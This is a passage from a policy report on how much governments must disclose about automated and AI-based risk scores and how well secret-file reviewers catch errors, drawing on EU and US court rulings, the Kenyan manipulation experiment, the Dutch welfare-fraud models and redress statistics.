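In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a system much closer to the engineer's. The case, C-817/19, came from a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains. It concerned an EU directive that requires airlines to send booking data, including phone numbers, to a special unit in each country. The unit checks the data against databases and criteria it has set in advance, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

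The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when staff individually checked the people the automated comparison had flagged and rejected the match for at least five out of every six. Human checks can therefore remove many errors, but staff may also have approved some wrong matches, so the figures don't measure how many of the remaining matches were right.

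Because of these errors, the court held that the system's suitability depended essentially on the human check. Staff must review every match under clear written rules and objective criteria before passing it to the police or another authority, and must keep records of the review. They may pass a match on only if they find grounds for reasonable suspicion. If their conclusion differs from the computer's, the authorities must prefer the staff's conclusion. The criteria for matching must also cover circumstances that point to innocence. These could include a recently reissued phone number, if the people writing the criteria think to include it.

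In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objects that the judges tolerated error-prone suspicion of travellers as long as someone reviews the results by hand.

The court was stricter about AI. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the judges held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. They reasoned that staff might be unable to find out why such a system had matched someone. The human check would then achieve little, and the person might have no effective way to challenge the result in court.

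This resembles the argument that an agency should not base a decision on a system whose results it cannot explain. But the ruling interprets one directive, and its ban covers systems that change themselves. An agency could argue that the ban does not cover a model that engineers train once, freeze and review before use. The court's concern about opacity would still apply if nobody could explain that model's scores.

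The Court of Justice of the European Union held that, before a lawsuit, the authorities must enable the person to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that the person can decide whether to sue, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria. Once the case is in court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The person must also be able to examine them, except where State security is threatened.

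The engineer could use these rights only if she knew that a match had led to her searches. In its discussion of these safeguards, the court did not expressly require the authorities to notify everyone the system matched. It seems to have assumed that a person with a decision to challenge would know about the decision.

### When a company claims a trade secret

The same court dealt with commercial secrecy in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The credit agency would not fully explain the result, citing trade secrets.

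The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. The agency could not meet this requirement by providing a complex formula, but it might by explaining how different data would have changed the result. This would solve the engineer's problem, because she would learn that a different phone number would have given her a low score.

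A company that thinks the explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests in that case and decides the claim. National law cannot set a rule in advance that trade secrets normally take priority.

The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not cover police work but normally covers benefits agencies, so it matters more to someone like the man with the deposit. An agency that made automated decisions with a purchased model could not refuse to explain them merely because the supplier objected, though it might still rely on a separate legal exception for investigations.

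### The essence of the grounds

Supporters of a fixed minimum rely most on *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. ZZ, a citizen of France and Algeria, had lived lawfully in Britain for 15 years and had a British wife and eight children. In 2006 the British government refused to let him back in on security grounds. He appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, where two special advocates argued for him on the closed material.

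The commission dismissed ZZ's appeal. It acknowledged in its public judgment that the government had disclosed little of the case against him, and nothing on the critical issues. It found that he had been involved with an Algerian armed group in the mid-1990s, but gave its reasons only in a closed judgment. Yet it found some of his answers credible on points that the government did disclose, such as trips to Italy and Belgium and possession of large sums of money. He may or may not have had equally good answers to the secret allegations.

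An English appeal court asked whether the government had to tell ZZ the essence of the grounds even if doing so would harm State security. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the government must prove that full disclosure would harm security, and that a judge must examine that claim independently. If the judge rejects the claim and the government still refuses to disclose, the judge must decide the case using only what ZZ has seen.

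If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence may stay secret, because revealing it could endanger lives or expose methods of investigation. But the person must learn the essence of the grounds "in any event". The court reasoned that the right to be heard would otherwise mean nothing.

The English appeal court took this literally when the case returned. According to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014), the court concluded that disclosing the essence is a minimum requirement and that confidentiality cannot justify withholding it. The legal scholar Herman van Harten also reads the EU ruling as requiring disclosure of the essence in every case.

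However, the ruling covers only EU citizens whom a member country refuses to admit. The court did not define how detailed the essence must be, and it left national law to settle what happens if a government won't disclose it. Ten years later the same court allowed a regulator to tell BA, the Belgian who wanted to see his police file, little more than that it had made the necessary checks. The rulings probably differ because ZZ was contesting a decision to exclude him, while BA was asking for access to data. If so, the engineer would have a stronger claim to an explanation if officials formally refused her entry once than if they searched her every month.

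### The No Fly List

American courts have adopted a weaker rule. The No Fly List names people who may not board flights to, from, within or over the United States. Government agencies nominate people for the list, and officials select those for whom there is reasonable suspicion of a terrorist threat. The process doesn't depend on AI, but it raises the same secrecy problem.

The plaintiffs in *Latif v. Holder* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 2014) were thirteen people, including four military veterans, who sued after being turned away from flights. Ayman Latif, a former Marine, could not fly home from Egypt with his family. He lost disability benefits of $899 a month because he missed the evaluations he needed to keep them. All the plaintiffs used the government's redress process, and the government sent them letters that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the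 No Fly List.

Judge Anna Brown applied the usual American test for fair procedure, which weighs the person's interest against the government's, taking into account the risk of error under the current procedure and the value of extra safeguards. She considered both interests very strong, but found a high risk of error because reasonable suspicion is a low standard and people who don't know the allegations can't correct them. She quoted an earlier ruling that simple mistakes may survive despite "potentially easy, ready, and persuasive explanations". In a related case, an official put a woman on the list by mistake in 2004, and the government did not discover the error until 2013.

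The government argued that people could ask a court to review their listing. Judge Brown replied that the court would read the same one-sided file. Her reasoning is a serious objection to relying only on an independent body. But she also made clear she would not order the government to disclose classified information.

In 2015 the government changed the procedure so that people refused boarding can learn whether they are on the list. If they are, they can ask for a second letter, which gives the criterion they met and sometimes an unclassified summary of the reasons. They can reply with evidence before the head of the Transportation Security Administration decides. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* that the new procedure fully satisfied the Constitution.

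Four of the plaintiffs remained on the list and continued the case. Three had received fairly detailed letters, for example about weapons training they had allegedly described to the FBI. The fourth learned only that the government had concerns about the nature and purpose of his trip to Yemen in 2010. An innocent traveller could at least reply by explaining the trip, but he would not know which part of it looked suspicious.

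In *Faisal Nabin Kashem v. William Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the government but held that people on the list are presumptively entitled to the full reasons and the evidence behind them. The government may hold back classified information that truly affects national security if it takes reasonable steps to limit the unfairness, such as providing a summary or letting a security-cleared lawyer read the file. It may withhold the information entirely only when such steps are not practical. The court found that the procedures were adequate for these four men, or that any shortcomings were harmless, and noted that none of the men had submitted evidence when he replied.

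### Whether the minimum is absolute

When no safe summary exists, *ZZ* still requires the government to tell the person the essence of the grounds, while *Kashem* lets it withhold the classified information completely. The Hague judges come closer to *Kashem*, since they left room for other safeguards to make up for missing information.

The passenger data ruling is less clear. The judges cited *ZZ* and gave people the right to examine all the grounds and evidence, but made an exception for State security. The exception probably applies only to the full grounds, so people would still have a right to the essence of those grounds, but the judges did not say so.

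The gap may be smaller in practice than it looks. A court that requires disclosure of the essence can accept a version with very little detail, and a government lawyer could argue that the sentence about Yemen was the essence. How specific the gist must be may therefore matter as much as whether it is compulsory.

### When a gist would expose a source

Governments reply that even a short gist can get someone killed. Suppose the engineer was a smuggler's accomplice, and the agency knew it only because an informant had seen her hand over a package. If only two other people were in the room, telling her the case concerned a package would narrow the search for the informant to those two. The agency could instead tell her only that it suspected her of smuggling, but then an innocent person in her place would have no specific claim to rebut.

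Supporters of disclosure answer that the government can keep its secret by giving up the decision or by basing it on evidence it is willing to disclose. When ZZ's case reached the EU court, British procedure already worked this way in one situation. The government could refuse the commission's order to disclose closed material or a summary of it, but the commission could then stop it from relying on that material or require it to concede the point. Supporters would extend this choice to cases where the secrecy is fully justified.

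Governments may sometimes reverse a decision rather than explain it. *The No Fly List and DOJ's Notice Concessions* (2014), a blog post by emptywheel, notes that seven of the thirteen plaintiffs were off the list after Judge Brown's ruling. It suggests that the government may have removed some of them to avoid explaining how it had identified them. That is a guess, and the government may simply have reviewed their files and found too little to justify listing them. Either way, officials may be more careful about whom they list if they might have to explain the listing.

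The government's best answer is that dropping a decision rather than disclosing its basis would sometimes be reckless. If a reliable informant reports that a man plans to bomb an aircraft, and even a gist of the report can't be disclosed safely, few people would let him board to comply with a disclosure rule. Officials could sometimes arrest him, search him thoroughly or put armed officers on the flight instead. The Ninth Circuit left open whether the Constitution might require measures milder than a complete flight ban in some future case. But such measures won't always be enough, so an absolute rule would either lead to deaths occasionally or acquire an emergency exception.

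The reply is weaker when the secret is a model's score. In the earlier border example, nearly all the flagged travellers were innocent, so the agency would lose little by not acting on a score alone. If officers look closer and find drugs in a suitcase, they can tell the traveller so. An agency can also plan for disclosure when it buys or builds a model by insisting that staff can state the main reason for each result in a sentence, a demand it can't make of an informant.

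Officials who must rely on evidence they can disclose may also be tempted to act on a secret score and record a harmless reason, such as a random check. The engineer would then receive a false explanation, and any facts she sent in reply would be useless. An independent reviewer with access to the secret file would therefore have to confirm that the stated reason was the real one and was sufficient by itself.

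## How much has to stay secret

An agency that refuses to give the engineer even a gist usually cites one of four dangers. People might change their behaviour to beat the system, a suspect might learn of an investigation, an informant might come to harm, or a software company might lose its trade secrets. These dangers arise at different levels of disclosure, so a good reason for hiding one detail often doesn't justify hiding the rest.

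| Danger | Disclosure that would usually cause it | When the danger ends |
|---|---|---|
| People beat the system | Naming inputs that are cheap to change, or saying how much each one counts | When the agency changes its method |
| A suspect learns of an investigation | Telling that person that officials used the system on them | When the investigation ends |
| A source comes to light | A gist containing a fact that few people knew | Perhaps never |
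| A vendor loses its property | Code, formulas or the trained model | When the product is out of date |

General descriptions of a system rarely cause any of this harm, but describing a covert programme can. If people learned that an agency read posts on one social media site, those with something to hide could move to another.

The argument that notice would tip someone off is strongest before the agency has done anything the person can see. A real smuggler whom officers had searched eleven times would already know that someone was interested in him, so confirming it would reveal little, though the reason might still be new to him. Notice is also less likely to expose a source when a computer found the link in airline bookings, but the agency would need to check whether an informant supplied the smuggler's number.

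Vendors have the narrowest claim to secrecy, since no competitor could rebuild a model from a sentence about phone numbers. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) point out in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* that vendors can also use trade secrecy to avoid scrutiny, even by the agencies that buy their tools.

There is little public evidence on how often disclosure tips off suspects or exposes sources, and testing this by experiment would be unethical. Evasion is easier to study, and it matters more for general rules on disclosure because an explanation given to one person could help thousands of others evade the system.

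### Which inputs people can change

Cofone and Strandburg argue that agencies and companies greatly overstate the risk of evasion. They say disclosure causes serious harm only if four conditions are all met. The system must rely on a loose stand-in for what the agency wants to know. People must be able to change the input that the agency discloses, and the change must be worth the trouble. The change must also improve their result without making them any more deserving of it.

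The last condition excludes some behaviour that looks like evasion. For example, if a tax agency reveals that large deductions attract audits, and people respond by claiming only what they are owed, the disclosure has improved compliance, which is the agency's aim.

The border model's inputs vary in how easily a smuggler can change them. He can't change his date of birth or his past trips, though he might travel on a false passport. He could easily pay by card instead of cash. Finding a companion to travel with would be harder, because the companion would have to share the risk or know nothing about it. The engineer's gist concerns his phone number, which he can replace easily and cheaply. But most smugglers probably suspect already that agencies compare phone numbers. Cofone and Strandburg note that naming such an obvious input reveals little unless the agency also explains in detail how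 it uses that input.

Some innocent people would use the information to correct a mistake. If the engineer changed her phone number and her score fell, the model would become more accurate, whereas a smuggler who did the same would make it less accurate. An agency that counts every such change as evasion will overestimate the harm.

Agencies also face the risk that claimants will share their gists. Someone who collected 500 could work out much of the rule, even though a single gist about a past bank deposit cannot help its recipient undo the deposit. This risk is a fair objection to telling everyone exactly how much each input counted, but a weaker objection to a gist that names only the fact in dispute.

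### From theory to a test

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Computer scientists later developed strategic classification, a theory of decision rules whose inputs people can change by spending money or effort. In an influential 2016 paper, Moritz Hardt and colleagues assumed that everyone knows the rule and responds to it.

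Others dropped that assumption. Nair, Eilat and colleagues (2021) considered people who try to learn a hidden rule and beat it. They defined the "price of opacity" as the difference in error between a hidden rule and a disclosed one, when the designer accounts for manipulation in both. They also identified conditions in which hiding the rule makes it less accurate, so disclosure is the better policy. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, examined what happens when the designer truthfully discloses only part of the rule.

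Suppose a rule pays someone *b* cents for each extra text message she sends, and sending *d* extra messages is as much trouble to her as losing ½*cd*² cents. Each extra message is then more trouble than the last, and she does best by sending *b*/*c* of them. A small *c* means that the input, here the number of messages, is easy to change, and an infinite *c* means that it is fixed.

### The Kenyan experiment

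In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured these costs in what they believe was the first real-world test of a rule designed to withstand manipulation. They recruited more than 1,500 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app resembled those that Kenyan lenders use to score borrowers, but it paid rewards instead of making loans.

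For the first few months, the researchers randomly assigned people either to ordinary weeks or to weeks with a reward for one behaviour, such as three shillings for each text sent in the evening. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour. The researchers estimated that a reward of one US cent per action would lead a typical person to send about 29 extra texts a week but make only about two extra calls. People also differed, and those near the top of the range found manipulation about twice as easy as those near the bottom.

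The researchers then offered rewards for resembling a certain kind of person. One message promised up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified the user as having a high income. Every participant received at least 50 shillings. Some people saw only the target and the reward. Others also saw the formula in plain words, with sliders that showed what they would earn by making more calls or sending fewer texts. The researchers chose at random who saw the formula, and nobody who had seen the formula for a target was later given the same target with the formula hidden.

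The payment was also set by one of two kinds of rule, chosen at random. The standard rule used the behaviours that best predicted the target when people behaved normally. The robust rule also accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change, and gave less weight to the easy ones. In the income test, the standard rule deducted about 0.4 cents for every text sent, because people with high incomes sent fewer. The robust rule deducted only about 0.1 cents and did not use the number of incoming texts.

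The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid with accurate information about them.

| Rule | People did not see the formula | People saw the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. If an agency switched from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust one, its error would rise by only 9.3%. These figures are averages over several targets, and the effect varied between them. For income alone, disclosing the standard rule raised the error from $3.55 to $3.68, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

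Secrecy protected accuracy in this experiment, even with the robust rule, so the conditions that Nair and colleagues described for preferring disclosure did not hold. But the people who never saw a formula still knew what the app was meant to predict, and that it used their calls, texts and apps. Even so, only 39% of their estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that the formula rewarded, compared with 75% among people who saw it. The loss of accuracy came from revealing exactly what counted and by how much, and an agency can give the engineer a usable gist without revealing that.

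Several features of the experiment probably exaggerated the damage. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge in their online appendix that they favoured targets for which the two rules differed, and that these tend to be more sensitive to manipulation than randomly chosen targets. Phone use also predicted the targets poorly. It explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and Cofone and Strandburg consider such loose connections the easiest to exploit. Participants also risked nothing by trying to fool the app, whereas someone who lies to a benefits agency can go to prison.

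Other features point the opposite way. A smuggler stands to gain far more than $10, has months to practise and can pay for advice. The result is good evidence that people respond to a disclosed formula and that better design can reduce the harm. But the 23% is not a reliable estimate for border checks or tax audits.

### Evasion outside the laboratory

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, collects examples of evasion in real programmes. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes, and manipulation followed on a scale equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. This shows that full disclosure can be expensive. But because officials had learned the formula, hiding it only from applicants might not have prevented the loss.

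Secrecy has also failed when people learned from the questions or checks they faced. When a census in Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions, people became more likely to hide that they owned one, apparently to look poorer. The question let them guess how their answers would be used. In Chile, inspectors stepped up their checks on vendors selling an endangered fish, and vendors learned from the extra visits how the inspections worked and how to avoid them. A smuggling gang could study the border model the same way by sending several couriers and noting whom officers stopped.

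### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Two Dutch cities disclosed much more than a gist by letting journalists examine their welfare-fraud models. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used its model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the details. The city handed over the source code, a list of the 315 inputs with their relative importance, its own performance tests and, eventually, the trained model.

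Rotterdam refused to release the model's training data, citing privacy. It sent charts summarising the data instead, and the journalists found thousands of real records, without names, in the code behind the charts. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, adds that most municipalities share much less. According to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), Dutch authorities that refuse access to such systems usually cite privacy and intellectual property. A gist that tells someone about their own file need not reveal other people's data or a vendor's code.

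The Rotterdam files revealed serious faults. By the city's own tests, the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. Braun and colleagues changed one characteristic at a time in the records and ran the model again. It flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch, and women 1.25 times as often as men. Being young raised a person's score more than anything else, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The city had written a program to check for bias but never used it.

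Braun and colleagues could not tell whether the model wrongly accused some groups more often than others, because they did not have the results of the investigations. Rotterdam accepted their overall findings and said its own checks had led to similar conclusions. It had already suspended the model in mid-2021. According to a story by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, the suspension came after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them.

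Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. In response to a records request, the city gave journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants, and they published their report in June 2025. According to a project summary on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, the city found bias in early tests and revised the model, but some bias, including against women, remained in a trial on live applications. The city then abandoned Smart Check.

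None of these accounts mentions anyone using the disclosures to escape an investigation. That is weak evidence that disclosure was safe, because both cities had stopped using the models by then. Rotterdam released the trained model more than a year after suspending it, and the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists September 2023 as Smart Check's end date. But Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier, undated page, describes Rotterdam's release of some of its code as if the model were still running, so a few recipients may have had a chance to use what they read.

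It is hard to see what recipients could have done with this information. Nobody can change their age, and a recipient who passed a Dutch exam to lower her score would be doing what the city wanted anyway. Someone could lie about having roommates, but investigators were already looking for that kind of false report. Disclosing a retired model can still reveal something about its replacement, since about 70% of the inputs in Rotterdam's first model were still in its last. The city declined to share details of the new model it was developing.

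### Why the evidence is thin

Agencies rarely publish evidence of evasion, understandably, because a report on how people beat a system would teach others to do it. Successful evaders also look honest in an agency's records. The public therefore can't tell whether an agency that warns of evasion has seen a lot of it, a little or none. Cofone and Strandburg advise scepticism, since a warning about evasion can also protect officials from embarrassment.

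An agency could show its evidence to an independent body in confidence. If smugglers had learned to avoid the model, for example, a growing share of those caught through tips or sniffer dogs would have low scores. The agency could also estimate the harm before disclosing anything. Björkegren and colleagues used their cost estimates to predict the effect of revealing each rule. For the robust rule, they predicted an error of $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. For the standard rule, they predicted $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64, so even a careful forecast can exaggerate the danger.

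An agency could ask experts which inputs are easiest to change, since it will not pay smugglers to practise on its model. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond. Their answers matched the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour fairly well, though they tended to think behaviour was easier to change than it was. Officials who make the same mistake will keep more secret than they need to.

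### A test for withholding

OMB has written a usable test for secrecy, although it applies to whole systems and not to decisions about individuals. *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) let agencies leave an AI use out of their public inventories only if they had a legal or policy ground, such as an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and justified relying on it. An agency could not withhold a system merely because the public never dealt with it directly, or to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. Even with a valid ground, it had to publish everything except the protected details.

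OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) keeps the test almost word for word, but OMB weakened the means of enforcing it. On its 2024 form, OMB asked agencies whether they wanted to withhold a system and, if so, why. It no longer asks for the reason on the 2025 form. OMB also dropped M-24-10's general requirement to publish totals for withheld systems, though agencies must still report how many of those systems have waivers from the risk rules. Without stated reasons, it is harder to check whether the dozens of AI uses that the IRS withholds from the public meet the test.

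The border agency could apply the same test to a letter to the engineer, going through her file line by line and withholding only what it could justify. It could easily defend leaving out the smuggler's name. But it would need a specific reason not to tell her that one of her contact details had caused the searches. An active investigation in which she might be an accomplice would be such a reason. The agency may well have one, and then someone else has to find the error without asking her.

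## Whether reviewers find errors without hearing from the person

The engineer's reviewer has her bookings, the smuggler's file and one phone number that appears in both. Two kinds of evidence help to show whether he would find the mistake without asking her: results published by some bodies that review secret files, and experiments on people who check an algorithm's advice. The published results come from real cases, but hardly any concern AI. Most of the experiments involve AI, or advice that participants believed came from it, but nobody was searched or refused anything as a result.

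### Travellers on the US watchlist

Some of the most detailed results come from the terrorist watchlist, which includes the No Fly List. It is only an analogy to an AI system, since officials nominate people for it, but it produces similar mistakes because screeners match travellers to it by name, birth date and other identifiers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal body that oversees counterterrorism programmes, published a report on the watchlist on January 23, 2025. According to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, the Board counted more than a million people on the main list, including about 6,000 Americans.

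GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) reports that US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent about 20,000 inquiries to the DHS redress programme between December 7, 2021 and September 30, 2023. Only 289 involved the watchlist. Officials changed nothing in 171 of these cases, removed 88 people from the list and moved nine to a less restrictive part of it. The other 21 people had never been on the list, but screeners had mistaken them for someone who was.

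About 41% of the 289 inquiries led to a change or uncovered a mistaken identity, although the reviewers heard very little from the applicants. Applicants can describe what happened at the airport and prove who they are, but they cannot respond to the reasons for a listing because the government normally refuses to say whether someone is on the list. Many faults must have been visible to an official who reopened the file.

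A removal doesn't prove that the original listing was wrong. GAO explains that officials may list someone correctly and remove them later, for instance because the person has cut ties with a suspect. But it also describes cases where an innocent traveller's identifiers end up in a suspect's record, which is almost identical to the error in the engineer's case. The public figures do not separate the two kinds of removal. They also don't include an error count for the other 19,700 or so inquiries. The engineer's inquiry would be among these, since her flag comes from a smuggling file.

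Leaving out the 21 mistaken identities, 268 inquiries came from people who were on the list, or about one for every 22 Americans listed. Officials removed or downgraded the listing in 97 of these cases (36%). The redress figures are consistent with 97 people deserving a change, if everyone with a good case complained, or with more than 2,100, if 36% of all 6,000 listings were out of date or wrong.

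The government could narrow that range, because it also reviews these listings without waiting for a complaint. The Threat Screening Center, the FBI-run office that keeps the watchlist, has a biannual review of the Americans on it. If those reviews removed 30% of the people examined, complaints would seem to do little to help reviewers find errors. If they removed 1%, either the people who complain would be an unusual group or reviewers would look harder when someone complains. GAO does not publish the removal rate. It recommended that the center monitor whether it completes the reviews on time. That recommendation was still open in August 2025, as were 22 of the other 23.

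A lawsuit can also prompt a review. When someone who has used the redress programme sues over a suspected listing, the centre gives the agencies involved ten days to send any new information, and it may then remove the person from the list. This can happen even if the government learns nothing new about the person from the lawsuit.

### Two tribunals with few successful complaints

By contrast, Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance, found for no complainant in 2021, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Investigatory Powers Tribunal*. It dismissed 70% of cases as frivolous or vexatious and made "no determination" in another 13%. *Powers and Safeguards*, part of a British review of surveillance law from the mid-2010s, had already put the share of hopeless complaints at around half. The tribunal received over 400 cases in 2023, more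 than twice as many as in 2017, according to Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained*.

The tribunal asks for no evidence, so it attracts many people whom nobody is watching. That makes a year without a successful complaint a poor measure of how well the judges read files. It also creates a risk for people with a real grievance, because someone the state is secretly monitoring may have only a suspicion to offer, whereas the engineer could at least list eleven searches.

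The tribunal sometimes finds errors that a complainant could not have known about. In 2015 it ruled that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had kept intercepted communications of Amnesty International for longer than its own rules allowed. The judges could establish this from the agency's records, without any facts from Amnesty. They first named the wrong organisation as the victim and corrected this the following week.

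Facts from complainants mattered more in a case that ended in December 2024. Two journalists from Northern Ireland, Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney, had suspected for years that the police were spying on them to find their sources, and there would have been no case if they had not persisted. The tribunal ruled that some of the surveillance was unlawful, cancelled an authorisation for it and ordered the Police Service of Northern Ireland to pay each man £4,000.

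Britain also has inspectors, at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), who do not depend on complaints. IPCO's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) has a chapter on errors and breaches and an annex on the serious ones. Public bodies have to report many of these errors themselves, and a count of successful complaints to the tribunal leaves out any error that reaches the commissioner this way.

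When the European Commission reviewed the transatlantic data arrangement in October 2024, Europeans had been able to use the US Data Protection Review Court for more than a year, but nobody had brought a complaint. The court had therefore found no errors and ordered no remedies, which reveals little about whether it would find errors if people used it. Later results will be hard to judge from outside, because the court sends every complainant the same statement.

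Neither tribunal's record measures oversight of AI. Both bodies examine how officials collected and used information, whatever technology they used.

### French police files

Indirect access, in which a regulator checks a secret file on someone's behalf, has produced a much higher rate of correction. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, reported in January 2009 on its inspection of STIC, a national police database of suspects and victims. Of the suspect records it checked in 2008 at people's request, only 17% were accurate. The police had to delete another 17% and correct the remaining 66%.

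Most of these errors left evidence in written records. French prosecutors often failed to tell the police that they had dropped a case or that a court had acquitted someone, so the database still listed the person as a suspect. A regulator could find the mistake by comparing the police record with the court's, without an explanation from the person. The engineer's reissued phone number would be harder to find this way, because only the phone company's records contradict the link. Some of the corrections were minor, such as a new label for the offence or a shorter storage period.

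The figures are old, and France has since replaced the database. They also come from people with a reason to ask, such as being refused a job after a background check. STIC was an ordinary database, so this too is an analogy. But an AI system that learned from such records would have treated many cleared people as suspects.

### The UN Ombudsperson

The United Nations Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people and groups it associates with Al-Qaida and Islamic State. A listing freezes a person's assets and bans them from travelling. Listed people can ask an independent Ombudsperson to review their case. The Ombudsperson sees secret material and also interviews the person, which makes the office the best available example of a reviewer who does both.

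*Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (Malanjum, 2024) describes the procedure. Richard Malanjum, who then held the office, would ask the relevant governments for information and, where possible, the documents behind it. He had 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified material. He would then travel to the country where the petitioner lived, meet the authorities there, and interview the petitioner or their lawyer at length. He would also research public sources himself before sending the Council's sanctions committee a report with a recommendation.

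The committee has granted most of the requests. The Ombudsperson's office had accepted 112 petitions by March 28, 2025, and 105 had gone through the whole process, according to Malanjum's *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente* (2025). The committee granted 72 of these (69%), which removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list, and refused 33. It can overturn a recommendation, but as of 2024 it never had, according to the United Nations. It removed another name on June 9, 2025, after considering the Ombudsperson's report, according to Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

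Factors other than interviews may explain why this 69% is nearly double the 36% for listed people in the American redress programme, so the comparison doesn't show that interviews double the number of errors found. The Ombudsperson asks whether a listing is justified today, so a petitioner who left Al-Qaida ten years ago can succeed even if the original listing was correct. More than half of the petitioners had lawyers, who may have discouraged weak cases. Governments also sometimes supplied little evidence. In the two cases that finished between late March and late September 2024, seven governments never replied to the Ombudsperson.

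Malanjum provides some evidence of how much the interview matters to the reviewer. In one case the UN ran short of travel money and he could not interview a petitioner in time. He asked the committee for a two-month extension rather than try to finish the report from the documents, and the committee agreed. In another case security concerns kept him from contacting the petitioner directly, so he spoke to a relative and a lawyer.

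People on other UN sanctions lists are a possible comparison group. Most of them send their requests to an office called the Focal Point, which passes the requests to governments and does not investigate them. The United Nations describes the office's work in yearly reports. The difference between its success rate and the Ombudsperson's would show what an independent investigation with an interview adds if the two handled similar cases, but the lists cover different conflicts and different kinds of people, from arms dealers to government ministers.

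| Body | Period | Cases | Result | Does it concern AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US traveller redress | December 2021 to September 2023 | 289 inquiries involving the watchlist | 88 removals, 9 downgrades, 21 mistaken identities | No, officials nominate people |
| Investigatory Powers Tribunal | 2021 | All cases decided | No findings for complainants | No, covert surveillance in general |
| US Data Protection Review Court | To the October 2024 review | None | None | No, signals intelligence in general |
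| French police file checks | 2008 | Suspect records checked on request | 17% deleted, 66% corrected | No, an ordinary database |
| UN Ombudsperson | To March 2025 | 105 completed | 72 requests granted | No, governments propose names |

The figures that come closest to covering an AI system are still those for EU passenger data, where staff rejected at least five out of six computer matches without hearing from the travellers.

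### What a low reversal rate can mean

A 1% reversal rate, which an agency may present as proof of accuracy, could equally be a sign of weak review. If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, the reversal rate is the share of decisions that are wrong multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The rate would be 1% if 1% of decisions were wrong and reviewers caught every error, but also if 20% were wrong and reviewers caught one error in twenty.

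A low reversal rate could mean that the agency makes few mistakes or that reviewers miss them. An inspector could find out which by planting known errors in the files that go to reviewers. Suppose the inspector adds files for 40 invented travellers with reissued phone numbers or outdated records. If reviewers catch 38 of the errors, a 1% reversal rate among real cases suggests that the agency makes few mistakes. If they catch two, about 20% of its decisions may be wrong. The result depends on how closely the invented cases resemble real ones.

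A second panel could also review a sample of the decisions that the first panel upheld, ideally with outside records that the first panel did not have. If it used only the same file, it might repeat the first panel's mistakes.

An agency cannot tell from planted errors whether the people affected by real errors are the ones who complain. Malanjum received no new petitions in the six months to late September 2024, and suggested that many listed people may not know that his office exists. The UN publishes the names on its list, whereas people flagged by a secret model cannot look themselves up, so they will be even less likely to come forward. An agency could test for this by reviewing the cases of a random sample of people who never complained. If it finds errors as often among them as among complainants, its low number of complaints is not evidence that the system works well.

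None of the bodies in the table publishes all of these figures. Planting test cases would be the easiest way to start, because the inspector would not have to contact anyone or release any part of a real file.

### How automation bias works

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher knows the right answer. They have mostly been about automation bias, which can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, or to act on a wrong suggestion. The engineer's reviewer is at risk of the second mistake.

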